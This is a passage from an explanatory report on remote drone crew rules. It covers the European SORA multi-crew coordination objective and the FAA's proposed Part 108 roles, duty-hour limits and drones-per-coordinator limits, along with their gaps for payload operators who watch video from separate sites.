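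In Europe and the United Kingdom, operators of riskier flights usually have to assess the risk and show the regulator how they will control it. The standard method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, includes a safety objective on multi-crew coordination. To meet it, operators need procedures that assign tasks and set out how crew members communicate, and training in working together. The operator is responsible for the operation as a whole, and the remote pilot for the safe conduct of the flight. A payload operator does not need a remote pilot's qualification just to steer a camera, but needs training from the operator if their duties are essential to the flight. Using the camera to check that a landing site is clear would be one such duty.

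The objective applies whether the crew shares a room or works at two sites, and it addresses the separated crew's main weakness more directly than Part 107 does. However, a written communication procedure is not enough on its own. The crew at Uruzgan had working radio and chat connections, but the analysts' most important message still did not reach the forces on the ground.

### Part 108 and the disappearing pilot

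The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the crew's sight. It was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the final version had been under White House review since July 10, with a legal deadline of December 7. The details below come from the FAA's August 2025 proposal, and the final rule may differ.

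According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would require a company with an operating certificate to have an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. These roles would replace the usual pilot, and neither would require a pilot certificate. Pilot Institute explains that legal responsibility would shift from individual pilots to the company, which would have to ensure that its supervisor was qualified. The supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's drones but would not normally operate them.

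A flight coordinator would need five hours' supervised experience with the specific model of drone, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking as drones become more autonomous. Practice in manual flying would be wasted on a drone that nobody can steer by hand, but such a drone must automatically handle the kind of failure that the pilots in *FleetScape* handled manually, such as losing its satellite position between two buildings.

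The FAA fact sheet does not list the payload operator as a separate post. It mentions background checks for the supervisor, coordinators and "other covered personnel", and requires flights to be run from access-controlled locations. It does not explain whether a payload operator at another site would count as covered, or whether that site would also need controlled access. An inspection company would need both answers before its engineers could watch the video from their own offices.

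The proposal's limits on working hours also suit flight supervision better than watching video. Pilot Institute lists them as 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week for operations personnel, with ten hours' rest in every 24. These limits may prevent exhaustion, but attention to a video feed fades much sooner, so a center would need its own, shorter limits on continuous viewing.

The proposal sets no single number of drones per person. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. A permit for aerial surveys, which include inspections and patrols, would limit the company's fleet to 25 aircraft without specifying how many people should supervise it. According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer's manual would set the number of drones per flight coordinator.

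Manufacturers are in a good position to know how often their drones need help, but they may not know what else the flight coordinator has to do. The same drone could carry packages for one company and search for missing hikers for another. If a manufacturer finds in its tests that one person can supervise 20 drones, that number applies only to the work tested. A company that also expects its coordinator to watch the video should run its own test, in which drones develop faults while realistic targets appear in the video.
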